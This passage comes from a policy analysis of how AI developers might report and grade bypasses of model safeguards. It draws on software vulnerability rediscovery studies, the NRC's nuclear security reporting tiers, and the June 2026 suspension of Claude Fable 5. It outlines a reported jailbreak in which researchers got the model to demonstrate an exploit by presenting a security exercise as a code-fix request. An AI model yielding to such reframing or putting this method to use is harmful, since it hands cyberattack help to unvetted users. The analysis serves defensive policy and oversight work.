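N is the total number of vulnerabilities in the program, b describes how quickly people find them, and t is time. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems and found no good evidence of one. In a wider collection of 1,391 vulnerabilities, even the more optimistic estimate had half remaining after two and a half years. He could not rule out that the discovery rate stays constant for long periods, which would make the supply of vulnerabilities practically endless.

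He drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this. If the supply is that large, an attacker is unlikely to find the same vulnerability as an honest researcher, so announcing it may only help attackers. In his simplified model, disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if:

p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

Here p is the probability that an attacker would have found the vulnerability anyway, C₁ is the cost of break-ins while only a small group knows about it, and C₂ is the cost once everyone knows. If C₁ is $1 million and C₂ is $4 million, disclosure is worthwhile only if p is above 80 per cent.

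C₂ is high for ordinary software because many people install patches late or not at all. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can update the safeguards for every user at once. If it does so before the bypass becomes public, C₂ could be close to zero for its own system, and reporting the bypass to the company is worthwhile even if p is small. Rescorla's argument is therefore weak against confidential reports to such a company. It is stronger for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot patch the copies.

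In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment replied that Rescorla's data were unsuitable because the dates in the database could be wrong by months and nobody had recorded how many people were searching for vulnerabilities. Ozment dated the vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 more carefully and found two models that fitted the data and showed the supply of vulnerabilities shrinking, but he did not consider this conclusive. A later study that he co-wrote, using more data, confirmed the decline but found that it started later and was slower than he had thought.

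Ozment also used Microsoft's security announcements to show that different people often found the same vulnerability within a relatively short time. On a cryptography mailing list, Simon (2004) had already objected to Rescorla's paper, saying that in his experience the bugs he found were closely correlated with those others found. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. If Simon is right, people find the same bugs partly because they look in the same places, which makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

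Better data on secret vulnerabilities came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the US research organisation RAND. It examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that use flaws with no public fix, collected by a private group between 2002 and 2016. The average exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the group's stockpile in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. These are minimum figures for rediscovery, because a second group that found the same flaw and kept it secret would not appear in the data.

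Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a practitioner at Exodus, a company that had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, who disputes the long lifetimes. In his experience, zero-days lasted closer to one year on average and about three at most.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low rate of rediscovery, which may both be true. Vulnerabilities may be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. Fixing one achieves little if they are numerous, because an attacker who loses it can find another. If they are rare and hard to find, each fix makes a real difference to the few attackers capable of using them. A low rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and it may also arise because people who sell vulnerabilities look for different ones from people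 who publish them.

AI bypasses could differ a lot from software vulnerabilities, since attackers write them in ordinary language and can automate the search at low cost. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rediscovery rate for them. Developers that pay for bypasses could calculate one by counting how often unconnected testers submit the same method. A method that several of them find is probably known to attackers too. Outsiders can hardly calculate the rate because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related bypasses bind participants to secrecy.

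### Which findings count as degraded

A protection claim makes it possible to treat some bypasses as degraded conditions without treating all of them that way. Suppose a developer claims that experts would need at least 200 hours to find a bypass that works for most questions about biological weapons. Testers could then discover any of the following:

| Finding | Example | Degraded? | Closest nuclear case |
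|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass that the claim allows for | A method that works for one question | No | A few leaking fuel rods, as expected |
| A bypass that shows the claim to be false | A universal bypass that took experts 10 hours | Yes | A generator panel built without its earthquake supports |
| A safeguard that is not working | An update that switched off the classifier | Yes | A stuck valve |

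A bypass that the claim allows for is still worth recording and usually worth fixing, but it gives a regulator no new information about the safeguard unless it combines with others to form what is in effect a universal bypass. For example, the claim is false if testers take less than 200 hours to find 20 narrow methods that together get answers to most of the questions.

A safeguard is degraded when a bypass contradicts the developer's claim about it, even if it works exactly as built, because it protects less well than the developer said it would and other people may have relied on that claim. The generator panel likewise never met the standard that the plant's safety analysis depends on.

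Whether the condition is also latent depends on when the claim became false. If experts could have found the bypass in 10 hours on the day of release, the condition has existed since then. If they needed a method invented last month, the claim may have been true until then. Both cases deserve a report because the public is equally exposed in both, but only the first resembles a design error that everyone overlooked.

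The wording of the claim determines how much a single bypass can prove. One success in 10 hours refutes a claim that experts need at least 200 hours. If the claim is that they need 200 hours on average, and every hour has the same chance of success, a search still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 hours. The developer could dismiss one such result as bad luck, but two or three would be hard to dismiss that way.

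A classifier that an update has switched off counts as degraded even without a protection claim or a skilled attacker. Ordinary harmful requests will get past it, and a routine test will reveal the fault. The nuclear criteria apply with little change, so the fault counts even if the other layers have blocked every harmful request so far, just as a damaged nuclear barrier counts while the other two still hold.

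The strongest objection to using protection claims in this way is that the developer writes the standard it will be judged by. A company that promises only to discourage casual misuse would almost never have to report a bypass, while a competitor that promised much more and fell slightly short would. The reporting duty might then lead companies to promise as little as possible, the danger Ortega saw in his own proposal.

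Commercial pressure partly counteracts this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast of models that withstand outside testers, and a company can't easily boast of a safeguard for which it claims nothing. It could still make ambitious claims to customers and cautious ones to the regulator, but the regulator could compare the two and hold the company to the stronger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that developers grade the severity of bypasses themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have reason to understate it.

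Nuclear operators have much less freedom to set their own standard, because the plant's licence or an engineering code sets the limits that define a degraded barrier. An AI reporting duty would also need someone other than the developer to set a minimum claim, and to raise it as models become capable of more harm. If the minimum is too low, developers will have nothing to report, and if it is too high, every safeguard will again count as degraded. Setting the right minimum requires evidence of what the best current safeguards can withstand, and developers hold most of that evidence.

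## How nuclear security rules handle vulnerabilities found before an attack

The NRC wrote the security rules in 10 CFR Part 73 with intelligent attackers in mind. They require nuclear operators to meet a minimum standard, which the NRC sets and can raise. They also cover weaknesses that an operator discovers before anyone has exploited them. People who compare AI safeguards with nuclear barriers usually cite the safety rules in 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 and leave out Part 73.

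### The attacker a plant must be able to defeat

The standard is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. For power reactors, section 73.1 describes a group of well-trained people who are willing to kill or die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, know which equipment to destroy, and may have help from someone who works at the plant. They can split up and attack from several directions. The section also covers vehicle bombs, insiders and cyberattacks.

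The public text does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2022) refers operators to a separate, non-public guide for the quantity of explosives. The secrecy makes sense because attackers who knew how many people a plant had prepared for could bring more.

The NRC raised the standard after the attacks of September 2001, but the standard has an upper limit. Under 10 CFR 50.13, operators do not have to protect a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. The NRC's predecessor adopted this rule in 1967, after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida warned of a possible attack from Cuba. A private company cannot reasonably prepare for missiles, and defending the country against foreign states is the military's job. Critics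 dispute the limit and wanted the design basis threat to include attacks from the air, but in 2007 the NRC declined and left defense against such attacks to the military and other agencies.

### Target sets and mock attacks

A plant's guards have to prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel, so the operator works out which combinations of equipment attackers would have to disable to cause either. Each combination is called a target set. For example, if either of two pumps can keep the core cool, the two pumps form a target set, and the guards need to keep attackers away from only one of them.

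The operator's protective strategy is its plan for stopping attackers before they can disable a whole target set. Much of the plan depends on timing. If attackers need 12 minutes to get from the fence to the second pump, and guards need 8 minutes after the alarm to reach their positions, the plan has 4 minutes to spare. A fault that delays the alarm by 5 minutes would then put the guards in position a minute too late.

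The NRC tests these strategies in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach a target set while the plant's guards try to stop it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. If the mock attackers win, the operator must put compensatory measures in place, temporary protections that cover the weakness until it is repaired.

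These exercises resemble red-team tests of an AI model more than the routine start-up of a diesel generator, because the attackers study the site and choose their own route. They are still artificial, since plant staff know the date in advance and the attackers get only a few attempts.

### The reporting tiers

The rules on reporting are in Subpart T of Part 73. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023) gives the wording in force on 5 August 2026. For a plant, the main requirements are:

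| Deadline | What the operator must report or record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, by telephone | An attack in progress or about to begin, or an official warning of one within 12 hours | Armed intruders break through the fence |
| 1 hour, by telephone | Actual, attempted or threatened theft of nuclear material or serious damage to the reactor; tampering that interrupts its operation; warnings of a later attack | Someone threatens to blow up the reactor |
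| 4 hours, by telephone | Actual or attempted entry by an unauthorised person; a previously unrecognised vulnerability that could prevent the protective strategy for any target set | Guards would arrive too late to save either pump |
| 8 hours, by telephone | A failure, degradation or vulnerability that could let people or weapons in, if the operator did not compensate for it in time | A vehicle barrier does not return to its closed position when the power fails |
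| 24 hours, internal record | The same kind of weakness, if the operator did compensate in time | A guard watches a gate whose alarm has broken |
| 60 days, in writing | A follow-up to most of the telephone calls | The operator explains why the barrier stayed open |

The 15-minute call lets the NRC warn other plants and the Department of Homeland Security, because an attack on one plant might be the start of a wider one. At this stage the operator only has to name the plant, describe the attack briefly, and say whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The operator may call the local police first, even if that makes the call to the NRC late.

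The one-hour tier can include events that involve no attacker. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, an operator should also call within an hour if a total loss of power to its security systems affects its ability to carry out the protective strategy. The guide describes the eight-hour events as unlikely to have a significant effect on security.

NRC inspectors can read the internal record when they visit, but the operator does not send it to the NRC. The record must include the cause of the problem, the compensatory measures, and whether the same thing has happened before. The operator keeps it for three years or until the licence ends, whichever is later. The written follow-up contains much the same information. The operator must protect any sensitive security details in either document from disclosure.

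Until 2023, every report of a physical security event was due within one hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) introduced tiered deadlines, explaining that a single deadline did not always reflect how serious an event was.

### A failed sensor, with and without a guard

Suppose a sensor on a plant's perimeter fence fails and an operator notices at once. Someone could now climb the fence anywhere along a 100-metre stretch without setting off an alarm. The plant's security plan sets a time limit, 10 minutes in this example, for compensating for the failure.

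If a guard is watching the stretch by 2:08, the operator has until 2 a.m. the next day to write a record and does not have to call the NRC. The repair may take a week, but the guard replaces the sensor's protection in the meantime.

If no guard arrives until 2:40, the operator has missed its limit by half an hour. It must call the NRC by 10 a.m. and send a written report within 60 days, even if nobody came near the fence. The sensor has the same fault as when a guard arrives on time, but here somebody could have entered unseen for longer than the plan allows.

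If an intruder climbs over the barrier, the operator must call within four hours of discovering the intrusion. If the intruder belongs to an armed group attacking the plant, the operator must call within 15 minutes.

Now suppose a technician finds that the sensor failed because of fog, and that heavy fog would disable all the other sensors. In such fog, attackers could destroy both pumps before the guards reacted. This vulnerability could defeat the protective strategy for a target set, so the operator has to call within four hours of recognising it.

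The four-hour criterion has no exception for operators that have already compensated for a weakness. Even if an operator posts extra guards along the whole fence, the fog threatened its strategy until they arrived, and the guide advises operators to call when in doubt. The operator could still argue that the fog no longer threatens its strategy, and the criterion's wording does not clearly rule this out.

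### What decides who hears about a weakness

The operator therefore has to call about only some of the weaknesses it finds. It has to call within four hours if a weakness could defeat the protective strategy for a whole target set. If a lesser weakness could let someone in, the operator has to call only if it did not put a substitute in place in time. It logs all other weaknesses in the plant's own records.

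Most of this approach is older than the current tiers. Appendix G to Part 73, which the 2023 rule removed (FindLaw still has a copy), already covered a "discovered vulnerability" that could allow unauthorised or undetected access. Operators had to report such a vulnerability within an hour if they had not compensated for it, and otherwise record it within 24 hours. The 2023 rule extended the one-hour deadline to eight hours and added a separate criterion for vulnerabilities that could defeat the protective strategy.

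The NRC's 1981 guidance required operators to report some events by telephone within an hour and others within 24 hours. In 1987 the agency replaced the 24-hour call with an entry in a log kept at the plant. Regulators who collect reports on lesser weaknesses may similarly decide after a few years that they do not need to be told about each one, as long as they can look them up.

The security rules are stricter than LaFlamme's supplement to the safety rules about when the reporting period begins. It begins when someone with the right training or experience notices the problem, even if the operator is still investigating. Operators may take some time to assess the problem, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not expect an exhaustive analysis. An operator that is still uncertain should call within the normal deadline and can withdraw the report later without penalty.

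The difference matters for AI, because a developer that copied the safety rules could spend weeks studying a bypass while people used it.

The operator is also not allowed to decide for itself that an intruder meant no harm. The guide leaves this judgment to government officials, who have more information about possible attackers. If they conclude that the intruder was harmless, the operator can withdraw its report. An AI developer has similar difficulty judging the intent of an anonymous user who breaks its safeguards, because a curious student and a criminal may send the same messages.

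### Signs of preparation

Under section 73.1215, operators must also report suspicious activity, such as people watching the plant from a public road, flying drones nearby, testing its security procedures, or asking employees about its guards. Operators have four hours to assess the activity and, if it seems suspicious, inform the local police, the FBI and the NRC, in that order. If an aircraft is involved, operators must also tell the local control tower.

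The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to report suspicious activity because attackers usually gather information before they strike, which gives the authorities a chance to stop them. After September 2001, the NRC asked operators to report such activity voluntarily. What they reported and how quickly varied too much, so the NRC made the reports mandatory in 2023. It does not intend to dispute an operator's judgment about whether an event was suspicious. Its inspectors check whether the operator has proper training, contacts and procedures, and whether it follows those procedures.

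### Computer systems

The Code of Federal Regulations covers cyberattacks in a separate section, 73.77, *Cyber security event notifications*. Operators must report a cyberattack to the NRC within one hour if it harmed safety, security or emergency functions, and within four hours if it could have done so. They also have four hours to report suspected attacks by people with access to the systems, and eight hours to report signs that someone is planning an attack.

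The operator does not have to make a call about a vulnerability that nobody has attacked, but it must record the vulnerability within 24 hours in the system it uses to track repairs. Unlike the rules for fences and guards, this section treats vulnerabilities the same whether or not the operator has compensated for them.

Nuclear security rules are an awkward basis for an AI reporting duty because AI safeguards resemble software more than fences, and the rules require the least reporting for newly found software weaknesses. An AI company could cite section 73.77 to argue that it should keep its own list of bypasses and tell the government only about attacks.

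The argument does not account for how hard a plant's computers are to reach. Nuclear operators generally isolate their most important control systems from the internet, so an outsider who knows of a vulnerability still has to get to it. This isolation works rather like a permanent compensatory measure. Anyone with an account can reach a public AI model, so there is less reason to leave its unattacked vulnerabilities out of the reports.

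### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with a framework that judges plants by their performance (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*). The text of the proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), gives efficiency as its aim and follows an executive order from President Trump. The accompanying *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include new guidance on suspicious-activity reports and cybersecurity.

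The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear security, objected on the day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the proposal. Its statement, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), argues that the changes are meant to save plant owners money and would let them weaken their defences dramatically. Separately, the NRC voted in April to refocus its security inspections on a plant's most important operations, using about half the previous resources.

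The proposal does not seem to have become final by early October 2026, so the tiers still apply. The inspection cuts matter for the comparison with AI because the internal records protect the public only if inspectors have time to read them.

### Few attackers at a fence, many users online

The nuclear tiers work partly because attacks on plants are rare. If people try to break into a plant once every ten years on average, the chance that an attempt happens during a particular eight-hour gap in the fence's coverage is about 1 in 11,000. The chance is higher if the attackers know about the gap, but they would have to watch the site to find out, and someone might notice them.

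A public AI model might receive 10 million messages a day. If only one in a million comes from someone seriously trying to cause harm, the developer receives ten of these a day, or about three in eight hours. Most of these senders will not know about a newly discovered bypass, but any who do can use it immediately, from another country, without risking arrest at a guarded site.

For AI, the deadline for putting a substitute safeguard in place therefore matters more than the deadline for reporting the vulnerability. An eight-hour reporting deadline does little good if the bypass stays open for a month. The nuclear rules partly reflect this, because operators do not have to report most weaknesses by phone if they compensate for them in time.

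### What could stand in for the guard

Posting a guard at a broken sensor inconveniences almost nobody. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a temporary filter that blocks requests resembling the bypass, but it will also block some legitimate work. At 10 million messages a day, a carefully trained classifier with the 0.05 per cent wrongful refusal rate that Perez and Sharma reported would wrongly refuse 5,000. A filter built overnight might wrongly refuse 1 per cent, or 100,000. The developer will be under pressure to remove such a filter early or narrow it until it offers little protection.

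The filter may also be easier to get around than the guard. A guard can see an intruder whether he climbs the fence or cuts through it, but a filter trained on one version of a bypass may miss the same request in another language. Someone has to attack the filter with variations of the bypass before a developer can say that it has compensated for it.

The developer can also take more reliable but more disruptive measures, such as switching off the affected function, restricting it to vetted users, or withdrawing the model. These measures work against variations of an attack that nobody has thought of yet, but they also stop people who use the function for good reasons. For example, a security team may lose the tool while trying to repair its own software.

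The NRC approves each nuclear plant's security plan, so operators do not decide alone which compensatory measures count. The plan also sets time limits for these measures. Without such a plan, an AI developer could call any quick fix a compensatory measure and avoid reporting the bypass. An AI version of the nuclear tiers would therefore need advance agreement on which measures are acceptable, how quickly the developer must introduce them, and who tests them.

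### Which parts of the nuclear rules still fit

The separation between calls and records is probably the most useful part. Almost all of the more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI models from the crowd-sourced exercise would belong in a record, but writing a separate entry for each attack would take too long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the paperwork under Part 73 takes an average of 2.4 hours per response. At that rate, 60,000 entries would take 144,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work for one person. Developers would have to group the attacks by method and write one entry per method.

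Target sets are a good model for deciding which bypasses deserve a call. Getting past one classifier while the other layers still hold is like reaching one of the two pumps, while getting past every layer and obtaining the most dangerous kind of help is like destroying both.

The comparison is imperfect. A plant has a limited amount of equipment, so engineers can work out which combinations matter, but an AI developer can list only the harms it considers most serious, as Perez and Sharma did with their eight questions.

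The advice to report when in doubt suits AI well with hardly any change, because a developer may need weeks to learn how many kinds of request a bypass works for. A developer that can withdraw a report without penalty has less reason to wait until it knows.

Suspicious-activity reports are harder to adapt. Few people probe a nuclear plant's defences, whereas users probe AI models all the time out of curiosity, for research or as a joke. Reporting all of them would overwhelm the police. But a developer can log every attempt on its own service, while a plant's guards may never notice someone watching from the road. The developer could search its logs for patterns, such as an account that sends 200 versions of one question about nerve agents. With so many users, it would also make sense for a regulator to follow the NRC and check the developer's procedures instead of each decision. The developer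 still couldn't see attackers who practise on their own copy of a freely available model.

The exemption for enemy states fits AI badly. A foreign agent with a paid account looks like any other customer, while a foreign army is easy to recognise. The military also defends nuclear plants against foreign missiles, but only the developer defends a model against such an agent. A rule for AI could still limit what a developer must withstand, but the limit would have to depend on the attacker's effort rather than identity.

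Developers cannot apply compensatory measures to models that anyone can download, because they do not control the copies. Under the nuclear logic, a serious bypass of such a model's safeguards would therefore always count as uncompensated and require a call. The call could not fix the existing copies, but it could give the government time to protect likely targets, for example by warning companies whose software the model can now help people attack.

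## Grading a bypass by severity: the Fable 5 suspension and what followed

NRC rules specify in advance which weaknesses nuclear operators must report and how quickly. No such rules existed for AI in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a single bypass of Claude Fable 5 was. The government restricted the model before they had resolved the disagreement, and the dispute prompted several proposals for grading bypasses by severity.

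### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems.

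Claims of a bypass came within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim, which Anthropic dismissed as not a real jailbreak. A separate report by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. They had made Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they reportedly did this by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards.

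On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. The US had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

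The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it removed the export controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government trusted the organisations that would use it.

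### Two accounts of the same bypass

The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the bypass. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. Anthropic at first called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that only verbal evidence supported it. If so, the company could have withdrawn the model as a precaution, but it could hardly have repaired the safeguard by 12 June, because it would have needed examples of the method to train a classifier against it.

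Anthropic then reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It accepted that the method worked but maintained that it had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. Its main evidence was that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the report, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration.

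Anthropic also described the work that the bypass allowed as routine defensive work, which is more debatable. At the start of July, it published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The list allows some searching for vulnerabilities but puts exploit development in a high-risk group that the classifiers should block. Security staff often write a demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, so Anthropic's description may be fair. Still, on a plain reading of the list, the model did at least one thing that its safeguards should have prevented.

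Outsiders have checked only some of the claims on either side:

| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's method got past the safeguards | Amazon | Anthropic reviewed the report and agreed |
| The bypass was serious enough to restrict the model | The administration | None known |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | None known |
| Fable 5's safeguards are very strong | Anthropic | A US government centre tested them and agreed, according to Anthropic |
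| The repair blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic | Unclear |

The government centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The department had issued the directive, so CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". This finding does not establish how serious Amazon's bypass was, because even a strong safeguard can have a serious bypass.

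Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, states that CAISI also verified the 99 per cent figure. Anthropic's announcement does not make that claim.

FAR.AI supplied a more independent result. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search costing more than $14,200 found no universal bypass of Fable 5. This supports the general claim about the safeguards, but nobody had said Amazon's method was a universal bypass.

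The claim about weaker models matters most for judging the bypass. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that fewer than 1 per cent of cases still get through, and that the answers in those cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure applies only to the method Amazon reported, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new variation.

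The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from legitimate users, though Anthropic does not say how many more. When a request is blocked, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. The Resilient Cyber article gives a first-hand example, in which a request to Fable 5 for recent research on bypasses was blocked and passed to Opus 4.8.

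This is a modest burden compared with 19 days without the model. Whether the bypass justified the longer interruption depends on the bypass's severity, which the two sides had no common way to measure in June.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic argued that there is no agreed standard for developers to decide which bypasses to fix first or for governments to decide when to act. At the start of July it published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only bypasses that help with cyberattacks.

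It has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four properties of the bypass, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
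| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the known method to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

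Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. If a bypass produced attack code that would impress a professional hacker but took a week of careful prompting each time, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. Suppose a bypassed model lists 50 vulnerabilities, but only two are real and it takes an expert to tell which. The gain is lower because the attacker has to supply much of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

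The developer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk. If one point tripled the risk, two points would multiply it by nine, whether they came from the same axis or from different ones:

3^a × 3^b = 3^(a + b)

Anthropic does not derive its method this way, although it calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. The formula helps explain why capability gain needs a special rule. If a bypass adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the extra risk is zero, however many people know the method. Simple addition would still give such a bypass points for being easy to use and public. Under Anthropic's rule, scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

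*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a bypass that produces only a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

### Why the level can rise but not fall

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the developer may raise if the scores seem to understate the danger. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. A single output, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, may be dangerous enough to need its own response. The developer may have no quick way to repair the safeguard. The bypass may also become much worse in combination with another one that is still open.

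The rule makes sense because developers score bypasses of their own products. A company that could also lower the level would be tempted to do so whenever a high rating was embarrassing or required expensive repairs. But the rule applies only to the total. The company can still choose a lower score on an axis, and a zero for capability gain alone reduces the level to CJS-0.

Anthropic promises to base its response on the bypass's severity level. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, it will begin temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also promised to notify the US government about "significant" bypasses and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

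### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real vulnerability, to show how the date of an assessment affects the severity level. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a small piece of software that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had bypassed an AI model's safeguards in December 2021 and the model had found Log4Shell, which no other tool or model could find at the time. The capability gain would have been large, so the developer would then have scored the other three axes. If the bypass worked only for this vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have kept the total down. The developer could then have raised the severity level, since a critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so.

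Suppose someone uses a bypass to make a present-day model find the same flaw, which every security scanner already detects and attackers can read about online. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. The model behaves essentially the same way in both cases, but other tools can now find the flaw too.

Amazon's bypass would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. In that case, Anthropic proposed a scale on which the finding that led to its model's suspension hardly counts. That is a reason to treat the proposal with caution, but the idea of taking existing tools into account does not merely serve Anthropic's interests, because CNAS had suggested it before Anthropic outlined its proposal.

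### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. It also uses four axes, most of which have a close counterpart in Anthropic's scale:

| What the axis is about | CNAS | CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request the bypass works for | Universality | Breadth |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task | Depth | No separate axis |
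| How much effort an attack takes once the method is known | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization |
| How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Diffusion | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful addition for cyberattacks, because a bypass that keeps working throughout a long autonomous task might let the model carry out much of the attack. Universality is wider than breadth in one respect, because it includes bypasses that work in several fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Anthropic's scale would count only the cyber part.

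CNAS does not combine its axes into a single score and is more concerned with who assesses a bypass. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, to set up a permanent process for bypass reports. They would reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, inform the rest of the government, and decide when the public can learn about it. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

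The government's response would depend on the result. For a minor bypass, the developer might only need to block the specific method used. A more serious one could justify broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users, or withdrawing the model completely. The government could also help likely victims protect themselves, for example by improving the security of systems attackers would target.

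In June, the agencies could have used this process to test Anthropic's central claim by running Amazon's method on weaker models. But CNAS does not say how quickly they would have to finish. The Commerce Department acted three days after the model's release, while Anthropic's review with Amazon and the government took about two weeks. A slow assessment would leave officials with much the same choice as before, between restricting a popular model on thin evidence and leaving a possible danger in place.

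### What grading can and cannot do

If a tutorial-level database attack and a public prompt for writing any kind of malware both got past the same classifier, a pass-fail test of whether the safeguard is degraded would give the same result for both. A severity scale distinguishes them and makes disagreements more precise. In June, the administration and Anthropic argued about whether the bypass was serious. With a scale, they could have argued about the testable question of whether its capability gain was zero.

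Other parts of the score depend on guesses about attackers, so two honest assessors could easily give the same bypass different scores. A developer cannot see criminals' private tools, so it may overestimate how much a bypass adds to what they can already do. Discoverability is even harder to judge. If Amazon's researchers did get past the safeguards with a simple request to fix code, the method looks obvious afterwards, but it is unclear how many other people would have thought of it.

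A single total also hides differences that affect how a developer should respond. A bypass that scores high on capability gain but is secret and difficult to use could have the same total as one that gives attackers only a little help but is public and easy to use. A developer facing the first has some time to prepare a careful repair, while a developer facing the second should assume that attackers are already using it.

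The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber writes that many organisations misused CVSS by using the score alone to decide what to repair, even though the basic score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that takes such factors into account.

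According to the article, the same problem will probably arise with AI. Bypassing the safeguards of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than bypassing those of a model that can operate a company's production systems on its own. The CJS scale doesn't account for what the model is connected to, which matters a great deal to the company whose systems it controls, though it may matter less to a developer deciding what to repair first.

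### When the comparison moves

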